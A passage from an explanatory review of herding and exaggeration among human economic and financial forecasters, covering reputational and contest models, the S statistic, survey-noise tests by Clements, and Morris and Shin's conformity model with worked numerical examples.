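It also makes the effects of age and experience hard to predict. Marinovic and colleagues read Avery and Chevalier's argument as suggesting that young managers stay close to the consensus because they know little about their own ability, while older ones exaggerate their differences from it. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's model predicts the reverse when the same manager makes a series of decisions that others can observe, with young managers impetuous and older ones jaded. Career concerns could explain either pattern, so researchers need to specify in advance which version of the theory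 they are testing.

### Forecasters who publish at the same time

Omar can copy Lena only if he sees her forecast first. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters report at the same time, so they can't copy each other, but shared public evidence alone gives them a reason to misreport, as Ottaviani and Sørensen had shown in 2006.

In the earlier example of economic growth, the public evidence points to 2%, the forecaster's private signal points to 5%, and her best estimate is 3%. If she publishes 3%, evaluators who think she is honest can infer her signal of 5%. They will later judge the quality of her information by how close that signal came to actual growth. She expects growth of 3%, so she would rather have them infer a signal of 3%. To achieve this, she must publish about 2.3%, the number an honest forecaster with that signal would publish.

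Evaluators who understand her incentive to shade her forecast will not take 2.3% at face value, and once they correct for it, she has a reason to change her forecast again. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that no equilibrium exists in which she fully reveals her signal. She can credibly tell evaluators that growth will be above or below 2%, but not by how much. Concern for reputation therefore makes forecasts vague, but does not necessarily pull them towards the consensus. Vague forecasts can also let a cascade form if other forecasters learn from them.

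Contests create the opposite temptation. Suppose only the most accurate forecasters win a prize, which they must share. A forecaster has the best chance of winning if she publishes her best estimate, but she would have to share the prize with many rivals whose forecasts are close to the public evidence. Moving slightly away from them hardly lowers her chance of winning but noticeably reduces the number of people she would share with, so she exaggerates how far her estimate is from the public evidence.

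Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives. Let v be the precision of the public evidence, τ the precision of the private signal, and θ the importance of reputation relative to winning. As before, μ is what everybody expects and s is her private signal. She publishes

(1 − α)μ + αs,

where α, the weight she gives her own signal, solves

vα² + τα + 2θv / (v + τ) = τ.

The growth example is consistent with precisions of v = 2 and τ = 1. With these precisions, an honest forecaster would use a weight of one third.

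| Importance of reputation, θ | Weight on her own signal, α | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only winning matters) | 1/2 | 3.5%, exaggerated |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 3%, honest |
| 7/12 | 1/6 | 2.5%, shaded |
| 3/4 or more | no solution above zero | a vague forecast at best |

Shading now survives in equilibrium because the contest makes the published number itself matter, not only what evaluators infer from it. A forecaster reports honestly only if the two motives balance exactly, so one who publishes her best estimate may have strong incentives to misreport that happen to cancel out.

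Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private signals a weight of 0.27, about twice the honest weight of 0.13, and concluded that the contest motive dominated. Their significance test treats the data as independent, although the forecasts concern only 33 annual outcomes. They acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, and that differences in forecasters' initial beliefs could inflate the estimate.

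They also consider a shock that hits after everybody has published, like the factory fire in the earlier example. Ottaviani and Sørensen had argued that a small shock of this kind leaves the incentives to shade or exaggerate much the same, though later authors partly corrected this argument. Such a shock can therefore cause correlated errors whether forecasts are honest, shaded or exaggerated.

### What each account predicts

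Hiding other people's forecasts would keep Carla out of a cascade and stop Omar from copying Lena, so it could show that forecasters influence one another, but not why. To separate the two motives, a researcher also needs to change what forecasters stand to lose by being wrong alone. An anonymous survey might do this, although Marinovic and colleagues report that forecasters often seem to submit the forecasts they have already prepared for publication.

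The table compares the accounts, all else being equal. Bias here means a gap between the published forecast and the forecaster's own best estimate.

| Account | Timing | Bias | If others' forecasts are hidden | If being wrong alone becomes more costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent updating on shared news | Each person revises on reading the news, whatever others do | None, though errors can be shared | No change | No change |
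| Information cascade | Later forecasters follow earlier ones; many may switch together after weak public news | None, but followers' private signals go unused | People use their own signals and disagree more | No change |
| Reputational herding, as in Scharfstein and Stein | Later forecasters follow earlier ones | Towards the earlier forecasts | Copying stops | More copying, except by people confident of their own ability |
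| Reputation when all publish at once | No order needed | Vague forecasts if only reputation matters; shading if it outweighs a contest | Little change, because public evidence is enough | Vaguer or more shaded forecasts |
| Winner-take-all contest | No order needed | Away from the consensus | Little change if people can guess where rivals will be | Less exaggeration |

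## Company analysts: testing forecasts against outcomes

Researchers can't observe an analyst's private best estimate, so they can't see whether she mov­ed her published forecast toward the consensus or away from it. But once a company reports its profit, they can check whether analysts' forecasts tended to miss the actual figure on the side nearer the consensus or the side further from it. Bernhardt and colleagues built a test on this idea, and researchers still use it.

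### The S statistic

The test treats a forecast as honest if the analyst thinks the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower, so that her forecast is the median of what she believes. In the earlier growth example, the consensus is 2% and the forecaster's best estimate is 3%. If she publishes 3%, growth will turn out lower than her forecast half the time. If she shades to 2.5%, that will happen only about 19% of the time, and if she exaggerates to 3.5%, about 81% of the time. (These figures assume bell curves and the precisions of 2 and 1 used before.)

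The test statistic, S, is the average of two shares. The first is the share of forecasts above the consensus at publication that exceeded the outcome. The second is the share of forecasts below the consensus at publication that fell short of the outcome. S is 0.5 if forecasts are honest, lower if analysts shade them toward the consensus, and higher if analysts exaggerate their differences from it.

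Suppose there are 100 forecasts on each side of the consensus.

| | Above the consensus and too high | Below the consensus and too low | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts, no common surprise | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Shaded forecasts | 40 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Exaggerated forecasts | 60 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Honest forecasts, bad surprise | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a recession that nobody foresaw lowers every company's profit. In each group, 30 forecasts that would have been too low are now too high. That raises the first share from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the second from 0.5 to 0.2, so S doesn't change. But Guedj and Bouchaud's herding ratio would rise.

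Other problems cancel in the same way. If all analysts are too optimistic, more forecasts are too high on both sides of the consensus. The same happens if analysts forecast profit before one-off costs and the database records it after them. Analysts may also share information, or know different amounts because they publish at different times. Neither affects the test, because an honest analyst's forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low given whatever she knows, including the consensus.

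The cancellation requires the surprise to raise one share by as much as it lowers the other, which will happen if forecasts above and below the consensus are about equally uncertain. Suppose instead that forecasts above the consensus typically miss by 2 cents per share and those below it by 10 cents, perhaps because they concern different companies. If a common shock then lowers every profit by 4 cents, the shares become about 0.98 and 0.34, and S is 0.66 even though every analyst forecast honestly.

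### German analysts in a bad year

In *Do German security analysts herd?* (2008), Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues applied the test to 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual profits from 1994 to 2005. They compared each forecast with the average of other analysts' latest forecasts from the previous 90 days, leaving out any published on the same day, which the analyst might not have seen.

| Year | All forecasts that were too high | Above the consensus and too high | Below the consensus and too low | S |
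|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 82.7% | 86.0% | 18.5% | 0.523 |
| 2001 | 68.8% | 78.5% | 35.7% | 0.571 |
| 2004 | 34.8% | 47.1% | 72.8% | 0.599 |
| 1994–2005 | 51.0% | 61.7% | 54.9% | 0.583 |

In 1998 more than four forecasts in five were too high, much as in the recession example. The two shares moved far apart, but their average, S, stayed close to one half. In 2004 most forecasts were too low, and the shares moved the other way. S was above 0.5 in all twelve years, which suggests that German analysts exaggerated in both good and bad years.

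S was lowest in 1998, but that doesn't show that analysts were more honest that year. If profits fell so far that every forecast was too high, the shares would be 1 and 0, and S would be 0.5 even if every analyst had exaggerated. A large surprise therefore moves S towards 0.5 and can hide a bias. Bernhardt and colleagues describe the test as conservative for this reason, and Naujoks and colleagues repeat the point.

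The test can also give a misleading result for two other reasons. First, managers may move reported profits towards the consensus forecast, which makes honest forecasts on either side of it seem to overshoot. Second, analysts may stick too closely to the last reported profit. If they all do this, their forecasts will seem to lean towards the consensus, even though they need not have looked at one another's forecasts. Naujoks and colleagues checked for the second problem and found that, across the whole sample, forecasts tracked the next reported profit better than the last one.

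### How much do analysts exaggerate?

Bernhardt and colleagues studied quarterly profit forecasts for 4,456 US companies from 1989 to 2001. They found no evidence that analysts herded by shading their forecasts toward the consensus. Instead, analysts tended to publish forecasts that were too high when their private information suggested a higher profit than the consensus, and too low when it suggested a lower one.

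Honest analysts would have an S of 0.5, so an S of 0.583 doesn't mean that 58.3% of analysts exaggerate. It could come from a few analysts exaggerating a lot or many exaggerating a little. In the growth example, S would be about 0.61 if every forecaster gave her private signal a weight of one half instead of the correct one third.

Zitzewitz (2001), in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, also found exaggeration, using regressions on forecasts by US analysts from 1993 to 1999. The usual regression estimates what share of a forecast's distance from the consensus turns out to be error. If the consensus is 2% and a forecaster's best estimate is 3%, but she publishes 3.5%, her forecast is 1.5 points from the consensus. On average, half a point of that distance is error, so the coefficient is one third. An honest forecaster's coefficient is zero. Unlike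 S, the regression measures the size of the exaggeration, but a few very large errors can distort the result. Naujoks and colleagues also warn that common shocks can make the results of regression-based studies misleading.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used both methods on 1,367,599 quarterly forecasts by 5,306 US analysts between 1985 and 2001. Their regression coefficient was 0.19, so a forecast 10 cents above the consensus was typically about 2 cents too high because of exaggeration. Counting forecasts gave a less striking result overall, with only 50.6% missing on the side away from the consensus. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 67.4% were too high, while 41.2% of those below it were too low.

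Averaging these two shares gives an S of about 0.54. The overall figure is lower because nearly two thirds of the forecasts were below the consensus, and general optimism makes such forecasts less likely to be too low. S removes this effect by weighting the two groups equally. Chen and Jiang thought that general optimism was not the only cause. In separate regressions, analysts gave their private information too much weight when it was favourable (a coefficient of 0.75) and slightly too little when it was unfavourable (−0.14). Adding the same amount of optimism to every forecast would have changed the average error but not these coefficients.

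The most recent large application is White, Gupta and Cohen (2026), *Examining Financial Analyst Herding Behavior in Collectivistic versus Individualistic Countries*. They calculated 28,588 values of S, one for each company in each year from 2010 to 2020, and concluded that analysts herd more in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual. But the average S was 0.607 in those countries and 0.613 in the others. Both are well above 0.5, so taken at face value, analysts in both groups exaggerate and differ at most in how much. Some of the values are also very noisy, since a company needed only four forecasts in a year to enter the sample.

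Huang, Krishnan, Shon and colleagues (2016) seem to contradict all this in *Who Herds? Who Doesn't?*, which estimates how strongly individual analysts imitate others. According to Fordham University's *John Shon investigates herding by sell-side analysts in forecasting earnings*, they found that more than 60% of analysts herd. Herding was more common among analysts who had less experience, worked at smaller firms, followed companies that few others covered, or forecast further ahead. Removing the estimated herding from the forecasts made them more accurate.

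Both results could be right, because a majority of analysts can shade while forecasts as a whole are exaggerated. Suppose that 60% of analysts shade slightly and would have an S of 0.45 by themselves, while the other 40% exaggerate heavily and would have an S of 0.75. If both kinds have the same mix of forecasts above and below the consensus, S for the whole group is 0.57. Correcting the first kind could improve their forecasts even though the group's forecasts are on average too far from the consensus. But Huang and colleagues' estimates of each analyst's herding depend on their model of how analysts form forecasts, while Bernhardt and colleagues' test doesn't need such a model.

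### Are analysts exaggerating or overconfident?

An analyst can overshoot the consensus while reporting her true beliefs. Suppose the forecaster in the growth example thinks her private signal is as precise as the public evidence, when it is only half as precise. She will give it a weight of one half and believe that growth will be 3.5%. She publishes this belief, so she is not anti-herding, but her forecasts will produce the same S as those of someone who believes 3% and publishes 3.5% to attract attention. Random noise in forecasts can also raise S, and Allayioti and Garratt offer noise as one explanation for similar results in their study of exchange-rate forecasts.

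Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the analysts they studied exaggerated on purpose. They cited the size of the bias, how it varied with the number of analysts following a company, and its pattern when analysts revised their forecasts. The relationship between the bias and the number of analysts was not consistent across countries. In the US data, analysts exaggerated less when more of them followed a company, but in Germany they exaggerated more, with S rising from 0.564 for the least followed companies to 0.610 for the most followed.

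Chen and Jiang looked for a difference between analysts who are good and analysts who have merely been successful so far. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast was on the same side of the consensus as the actual profit. This measure doesn't depend on whether she exaggerates her difference from the consensus. If the consensus is that profit will grow 2% and it grows 3%, forecasts of 2.5% and 3.5% both count as successes. They measured her track record the same way, but only with forecasts whose outcomes she already knew.

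If overconfidence explains the results, they reasoned, analysts should exaggerate more after a run of successes, because people tend to credit success to their own skill. Analysts with equally good records should exaggerate equally, whatever their true ability, because they can't act on an ability they don't know. If analysts exaggerate on purpose, however, less able ones should exaggerate more, because they have less of a future in the profession to protect and a lucky bold forecast can make them look skilled.

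The results fitted the second account better. Chen and Jiang estimated that, among analysts with similar records, one at the 25th percentile of ability gave favourable private information 79% more excess weight than one at the 75th percentile. For unfavourable information, the difference was 64%. Among analysts of similar ability, those with better records also exaggerated more, but both accounts predict that. Analysts exaggerated favourable news more when heavy trading in the company's shares meant their employers could earn more in commissions.

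However, the result for ability doesn't require deliberate exaggeration. Analysts might know roughly how good they are but underestimate how much they differ from their colleagues. Suppose an able analyst should give her signal a weight of 0.40 and a weak analyst should give hers 0.20, but they use 0.45 and 0.30. The weak analyst then overweights her signal by 50% and the able one by only about 13%, even though both publish exactly what they believe. The able analyst's forecasts would still typically be about 6% further from the consensus than the weak one's. This would fit Chen and Jiang's finding that abler analysts tend to stand further from the consensus, which they took as a sign that analysts know something about their own ability.

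The link with share trading is harder to explain as honest error, although heavily traded companies may differ from others in ways that also affect forecasts. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives play the larger role, but they don't claim to have ruled out overconfidence, and they acknowledge that their measures of ability and incentives are imperfect.

In their evidence on timing, the share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high fell from about 80% two years before the profit announcement to 50% a month before it. The share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low rose from about 25% to 50%. The average of the two shares fell only from roughly 53% to 50%. So analysts became less optimistic as the announcement approached, perhaps because investors remember a recent mistake better, but we can infer little from this about whether they exaggerated their differences from the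 consensus.

### Following others without shading

Analysts might be following one another even if S were exactly 0.5. Suppose the consensus for a company's profit is 100 cents per share, and an analyst known for her industry contacts publishes 110. Ten others read her forecast, give it the weight it deserves and publish 108. If, given what they know, the profit is equally likely to be above or below 108, half of such forecasts will be too high. They contribute 0.5 to the first share, as they would if each of the ten had reached 108 alone.

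The same is true in an information cascade like Carla and Dev's, because nobody in it shades their forecast. Someone forecasting profits in Carla's position might publish whatever the earlier forecasts imply, and her forecast could still be equally likely to be too high or too low. If she copied the consensus exactly, the test would leave her forecast out, because it would be neither above nor below the consensus.

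Copying can even raise S. The well-connected analyst might believe 105 but publish 110 to win attention, and the other ten might trust her and publish 110 too. All eleven forecasts would then be above the old consensus and most would probably be too high, so the test would indicate anti-herding even though the other ten had copied her. S measures whether forecasts lean towards or away from the consensus, and analysts who copy one person may be moving away from it.

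The results for company analysts are therefore evidence against a general tendency to shade forecasts towards the consensus, but not against analysts influencing one another. Nobody can calculate S for forecasts of when AGI will arrive until there are outcomes to compare them with.

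## Macroeconomic surveys and false signs of herding

Economists who forecast next year's growth usually revise their forecasts many times, and before each revision they can read what other economists forecast in the last survey. Researchers can therefore look directly for imitation. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, did this with forecasts of growth in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan for 1993 to 1996. The forecasts came from Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey of banks and other firms. A firm could forecast the same year's growth up to 24 times, from two years ahead to one month ahead.

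They fitted this equation:

new forecast = a + b × (own old forecast) + c × (old consensus) + d × (old spread).

"Old" means the previous month's, and the spread is the standard deviation of the firms' forecasts. If b is close to 1, the firm seldom changes its forecast. If c is positive, a firm with a given old forecast tends to forecast more growth after a month in which the others forecast more. Gallo and colleagues took a positive c as a sign of imitation.

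For 17 US firms they estimated

new forecast = 0.38 + 0.85 × (own old forecast) + 0.04 × (old consensus) − 0.20 × (old spread).

All four numbers differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but the effect of the consensus is tiny. With an old forecast of 3%, an old consensus of 2% and a spread of half a point, the equation gives a new forecast of 2.91%, compared with 2.95% if the old consensus had been 3%. Gallo and colleagues nevertheless thought imitation was quite strong in the US, because a single equation fitted all 17 firms. But firms can also respond alike because they read the same statistics.

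In the UK, the weight on the old consensus was significantly positive for 19 of 31 firms and reached 0.61 for one of them. None of the five firms that stuck most closely to their own old forecasts was among the 19.

Gallo and colleagues feared that imitation might lead a whole group of forecasters to the wrong number. In the last month of the survey for 1995, forecasts of US growth that year ranged from 2.6% to 3.4%, but the first official figure was 2.1%. A late surprise, or a change in how statisticians measure growth, could also have made every forecast too high.

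### Why an old consensus can predict a revision

Suppose a weak report on retail sales comes out on the day of the March survey. Most economists read it before they reply and forecast growth of 2%. Nina has already sent in her forecast of 3%. By April she has read the report and lowers her forecast to 2%, which matches the March consensus even though she never looked at it.

The March consensus predicts Nina's revision because it contained news she didn't yet have. Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a new forecast reflects new information or imitation.

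Clements went further in his 2018 study. He worked out what several tests for herding would show if no forecaster ever looked at another's forecast. In his model, inflation follows the rule

inflation now = ρ × (inflation last quarter) + shock,

where inflation is measured from its long-run average and ρ is the share of last quarter's inflation that carries over. Each forecaster knows last quarter's figure and has a private signal about the present one. She forecasts

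(1 − λ) × ρ × (inflation last quarter) + λ × (private signal) + noise,

where λ is the weight that her private signal deserves, given its precision.

Noise here means any part of a forecast that makes it differ from others without making it more accurate. Clements lists several sources besides plain mistakes. Forecasters may give their private signals too much or too little weight, rely on their own fixed views of where inflation will settle, or use different statistical models. Some may also forecast high because they fear underpredicting inflation more than overpredicting it. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) warns that a substantial part of what people report in surveys of expectations may be noise, partly because respondents know little about what they are asked to forecast.

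Noise that changes from one survey to the next distorts the test results. A fixed bias, such as an economist adding the same half point to every forecast, does not, because Clements fits a separate equation to each forecaster and the constant in it absorbs the bias.

### Three tests and what noise does to them

The weights test adapts the equation of Gallo and colleagues. They had used the consensus from the same survey as the forecaster's old forecast, which she couldn't have seen when she made it. Clements replaced it with the consensus from one survey earlier and left out the spread:

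new forecast = a + b × (own old forecast) + c × (older consensus).

He then asked whether c is zero, and whether b and c add up to 1.

The revision test asks whether forecasters who stood apart from the group later move back towards it:

new forecast − old forecast = a + k × (old forecast − older consensus).

A negative k counts as herding and a positive k as anti-herding.

The error test is a regression version of the test by Bernhardt and colleagues that produces S:

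outcome − forecast = a + m × (forecast − previous consensus).

If forecasters bias their forecasts towards the consensus, forecasts above it will tend to be too low, so m will be positive. A negative m counts as anti-herding.

Now suppose that Ivo never looks at anybody else's forecast. All the evidence points to inflation of 2% and the consensus is 2%, but he makes a slip and publishes 2.4%. Next quarter he doesn't repeat the slip, so he publishes 2%. His return to 2% counts as herding under the revision test. If inflation turns out to be 2%, his first forecast was both too high and above the consensus, so it counts as anti-herding under the error test.

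In the model of Clements, the slopes of the two tests are

k = −Vn / (ρ²K + Vn) and m = −Vn / (K + Vn),

where K = Vw[λ + ρ²(1 − λ)²], Vw is the variance of the shocks to inflation and Vn the variance of the noise. The denominator in each case is the variance of the distance between the forecast and the consensus. Each slope is therefore minus the share of that variance that comes from noise. Without noise both slopes are zero, however much private information forecasters have. If ρ and λ are both one half, shocks are typically 1 point and noise is typically half a point, k is −0.64 and m is −0.31.

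Noise affects the weights test too. Ivo's old forecast of 2.4% is a poor guide to what he knew, while the older consensus averages out slips like his. The equation therefore gives the consensus a positive weight, c, even though no forecaster used the consensus. But when forecasters differ only because of noise, b falls by as much as c rises, and the two still add up to 1, so Clements considers their sum a more reliable guide than c alone.

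### What the US survey shows

Clements applied the tests to forecasts of inflation and output growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. His abstract gives the period as 1981 to 2013, but his data description begins with the survey of late 1968. At each horizon, he tested about 150 forecasters who had at least ten suitable pairs of forecasts. The table shows the share of forecasters with a statistically significant result, and the ranges cover the horizons.

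| Result | Usual reading | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights test: c is not zero | Herding or anti-herding | 24–31% | 20–29% |
| Weights test: b and c don't add up to 1 | Herding or anti-herding | 17–18% | 13–20% |
| Revision test: k is negative | Herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Revision test: k is positive | Anti-herding | 0% | 0–6% |
| Error test: m is negative | Anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% |
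| Error test: m is positive | Herding | 0–2% | 2–3% |

A researcher would conclude that most inflation forecasters herd if they ran only the revision test, but that most anti-herd if they ran only the error test. If the tests cover the same people, at least a fifth of them must have received both labels. Among the 50 to 60 forecasters with at least 30 pairs of forecasts, that share rises to at least 40%.

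Clements reads this as evidence against both herding and anti-herding. Noise would make both k and m negative, as they are here, without changing the sum of b and c. The sum differs from 1 for more than the 5% of forecasters expected by chance, but for far fewer than the other two tests pick out. Longer records also support his reading. They make real effects easier to detect, and among forecasters with at least 30 pairs, the revision and error tests give significant results more often for inflation. But the share whose weights don't add up to 1 hardly changes.

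### Why herding remains possible

The study doesn't prove that herding is absent. Suppose an economist's old forecast is 3%, the older consensus is 2%, and she moves a fifth of the way towards the consensus just to fit in. Her new forecast is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 2%, or 2.8%. The weights add up to 1, so the part of the weights test that Clements trusts most would not detect her herding. He shows that the revision test is the weights test with the sum fixed at 1.

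The error test can also miss herding if forecasts are noisy enough. Suppose an economist always halves the distance between her best estimate and the consensus, then adds noise that is typically larger than the remaining distance. Halving the distance raises m, but the noise lowers it by more, so she counts as an anti-herder under the test.

The case against anti-herding is even weaker. The forecaster in the earlier growth example expects 3% growth when the consensus is 2%, but publishes 3.5% to stand out. On average her forecast is half a point too high, so m is negative. By the next survey, official figures have replaced her private signal and her forecast tends to fall back, so k is negative too. Deliberate exaggeration therefore has the same effect on these two tests as noise. Clements treats putting too much weight on private signals as a source of noise, but his tests can't show whether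 a forecaster does this by mistake or on purpose.

Gemmi and Valchev (2026) argue in *Biased surveys* that part of what looks like noise in macroeconomic surveys is deliberate anti-herding. They find that professional forecasters respond too strongly to their private information, and that this bias is missing from forecasts that carry no strategic incentives.

### When forecasters lack information that others have

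So far, forecasters in the model have known last quarter's inflation exactly, but real official figures can be revised. Gallo and colleagues report that the figure for US growth in 1994, for example, was first 4.0% and later 3.5%. Clements therefore also examines noisy information, where forecasters only ever see imperfect signals of the truth and don't use the consensus.

The consensus then contains information that no single forecaster has, because it averages many people's signals. If Nina's forecast is well above it, her signals have probably been too high. Later signals will tend to bring her forecast down, even if she never reads the survey, so her k is negative. Her forecast will also tend to exceed the outcome, which makes m negative. In this case b and c add up to more than 1, so even the more reliable part of the weights test can give a false alarm. Clements accepts that his results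 fit noisy information about as well as they fit noise.

Infrequent updating can have a similar effect. Suppose that all forecasters expect growth of 2% until news in October points to 3%. Half of them update at once, and the October consensus rises to 2.5%. Nina, one of the other forecasters, is busy and repeats her 2% forecast in October and January. In April she studies the news and moves to 3%. Her January forecast was below the October consensus and her next revision was upwards, so the revision test counts it as herding, even though she was only responding late to the news.

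Researchers can also find false signs of herding if they assume that forecasters knew a consensus they had not seen. In Clements's basic model, a forecaster's distance from the average of the survey she is answering comes only from noise and the error in her private signal. Neither lasts until the next survey, so on average the whole distance disappears and k is exactly −1, even without noise.

When Clements used the consensus from the same survey, the share of forecasters who seemed to herd by the revision test rose, as expected, to 74–78% for inflation and 62–70% for output growth at the horizons shown in the table.

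But a test based on a consensus from months ago could miss some herding. Professional economists talk to one another and read the newspapers, so they may have a good idea of the current consensus before anyone publishes it, and may herd towards that instead.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Of the twenty earlier studies that Clements lists, seven report herding or imitation and nine report anti-herding. Six of the seven appeared by 2003, and eight of the nine appeared in 2010 or later. Forecasters may have changed, but the methods also changed. Jan-Christoph Rülke is an author of eight of the nine anti-herding studies, and several of these use the test by Bernhardt and colleagues, in which noise biases results towards anti-herding. The nine results are therefore not independent of one another.

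One of them, *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* (Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2012), uses more than 20,000 forecasts of the number of new homes builders would start. For forecasts of the current year, S was 0.58 in Canada, 0.65 in Japan and 0.60 in the United States, all well above 0.5. In Canada and the United States, forecasters with a higher S were also less accurate. Pierdzioch and colleagues suggest that these forecasters may give up accuracy to stand out and win customers. Noise would produce the same link, because random mistakes make a forecaster less accurate and also raise S.

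Clements had himself used the test by Bernhardt and colleagues in an earlier study of US forecasts for whole calendar years, *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (2015). The test suggested that forecasters exaggerate their differences at most horizons but herd at the shortest one.

The same method can also give opposite results for two markets in one country. Fujiwara, Ichiue and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Markets Forecasts Revisited*, studied a monthly survey of Japanese professionals and found apparent herding in forecasts of share prices, but the reverse in forecasts of bond yields. When they replaced the group's past average with each forecaster's own past forecast, the coefficient measuring the influence of the past rose from 0.036 to 0.167 for share prices three months ahead. The apparent herding in share prices was therefore at least partly forecasters'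 attachment to their own earlier views.

Others have looked for herding in the spread of forecasts. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, found that disagreement about US growth in the Blue Chip survey, measured by variance, fell by more than 70% between 1977 and 2011. Over the same period, consensus forecasts made 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate. They reasoned that a calmer economy should have reduced both disagreement and errors, whereas herding would reduce disagreement but increase consensus errors.

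However, a few large surprises late in a calm period, such as the 2008 recession, could produce the same combination. Ferderer and Freedman also count adopting similar computer models as herding, although economists who share a model may not be responding to one another's forecasts.

*Assessing Macro-Forecaster Herding* studies two kinds of forecast from the same forecaster to try to tell whether she uses the consensus to improve her accuracy or for some other, strategic reason. One kind is for a fixed date that gets closer with each survey, and the other is for a date that is always the same distance ahead.

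## Do forecasters give public news the right weight?

A forecaster who wants to agree with others has a reason to give public news extra weight, because she knows the others have seen it too. Researchers can therefore test whether forecasters give public news the weight its precision justifies.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They built on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest in which people win by guessing what others will choose. In their model, everybody wants to be close both to the truth and to everybody else. A number r between 0 and 1, called conformity here, measures how much closeness to others matters. Each person chooses

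(1 − r) × (her best estimate) + r × (the average forecast she expects from others).

In the earlier growth example, the public evidence was 2%, the forecaster's private signal was 5% and her best estimate was 3%. If r is 0.5, she should publish a figure halfway between her best estimate and the others' average forecast, which she has to guess because everyone publishes at once. She expects their private signals to average 3%, since that is her best estimate of growth. If they give those signals the honest weight of one third, their forecasts will average 2.33%, and she should publish 2.67%. But the others also want to be close to one another and will stay nearer to 2%, so she lowers her forecast again. After all such adjustments, her forecast is 2.6%.

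In general, if tx is the precision of the private signal and ty that of the public signal, the weight on the private signal is

(1 − r)tx / [(1 − r)tx + ty].

With tx = 1, ty = 2 and r = 0.5, the private signal gets a weight of one fifth and the public signal gets the rest. Honest forecasters, for whom r is zero, also move with public news, even if they never communicate. Conforming forecasters move too far, but Morris and Shin stress that this need not be irrational.

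People who want to differ from one another give their private signals too much weight instead. The formula covers this case if r is negative. With r = −1, the forecaster in the growth example publishes 3.5%, the same figure she published when she exaggerated to win a contest.

When forecasters conform strongly, new public evidence can make their forecasts less accurate. Suppose r is 0.75 and private signals have a precision of 1. Without public evidence, each forecaster's error has a variance of 1. A weak public signal with a precision of 0.125 raises the variance to 1.33, because forecasters give it so much weight. Forecasts are more accurate than with no public signal only if the signal's precision exceeds 0.5.

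### Two groups that look the same

Compare an honest group with a conforming one:

| | Honest group | Conforming group |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, r | 0 | 0.5 |
| Precision of private signals, tx | 1 | 1 |
| Precision of the public signal, ty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight the public signal gets | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight the public signal deserves | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Variance of forecasts around the group's average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
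| Variance of the error that all forecasters share | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In both groups, a forecaster who starts from her private signal moves halfway to the public signal when she sees it. Forecasters also disagree with each other by the same amount within each group. We therefore cannot tell the two groups apart using only point forecasts (single numbers without a stated uncertainty) for a single event whose outcome is still unknown.

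A researcher could tell the two groups apart with a long record of outcomes. In a large group the private errors cancel, so the average forecast is wrong only because of the error in the public signal. Its squared error would average 0.25 in the honest group and 0.5 in the conforming one. But squared errors vary a lot, so the researcher would need about 45 independent outcomes, or 45 years of annual growth figures, to keep the risk of mistaking either group for the other down to 5%.

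Even such a record couldn't show that the forecasters wanted to conform, because r only shrinks tx relative to ty in the formula. Honest forecasters who think the public signal is twice as precise as it is would publish the same numbers as the conforming group, and so make the same errors.

### What stated uncertainty can add

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jia, Keppo and Satopää, 2023) extends the model to forecasters who publish a probability distribution, as some AGI forecasters do. Each forecaster reports a central forecast and a variance to show how unsure she is. She wants her distribution to score well against the outcome and to resemble other people's.

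Conforming forecasters' central forecasts follow Morris and Shin's formula, but these forecasters also claim to be less certain than they are. A wider distribution covers more of the numbers that others may have published. A forecaster far from the public signal expects to be far from the others too, so she widens her distribution more.

In slides for a talk on the study, Satopää, Jia and Keppo give a formula for the stated variance. If f is the forecaster's central forecast, y is the public signal and D stands for (tx + ty)² − r·tx², their result can be written as

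stated variance = [(1 + r)tx + ty] / D + r·ty² / [(1 − r)D] × (f − y)².

In the honest group above, r is zero and every forecaster states a variance of 0.5. In the conforming group, a forecaster at the public signal states a variance of 1.14, and one two points away states 1.71. Stated variances would therefore distinguish the conforming group from the honest group, and also from honest forecasters who overrate the public signal, since they too would state 0.5.

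Even probability distributions can leave some doubt about how much forecasters conform. Jia and colleagues show that point forecasts of one outcome are compatible with infinitely many combinations of conformity and signal precision, however many forecasters there are. If the forecasters also state variances, at most two combinations remain. In one simulation, the forecasts fit a conformity of 0.1 with private and public precisions of 1 about as well as a conformity of 0.31 with a private precision of 2.20 and a public precision of 0.64. The public signal gets a weight of about 53% under the first combination and 30% under the second. When two combinations remain, the one with more conformity always has more precise private signals.

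Probability forecasts of several outcomes can show how much forecasters conform, if they conform equally on all the outcomes but have better information about some than about others. Enough of these forecasts leave only one solution, while point forecasts still leave infinitely many.

Jia and colleagues applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2019, which had about 40 forecasts for each outcome and covered inflation, output growth and unemployment in the current year and the next four. They also used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They estimated that forecasters devote, on average, about 19% of their effort to resembling one another (r = 0.19). This is a modest amount, which would move the published forecast in the growth example from 3% to about 2.86%. Estimated conformity rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose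 again until 2019.

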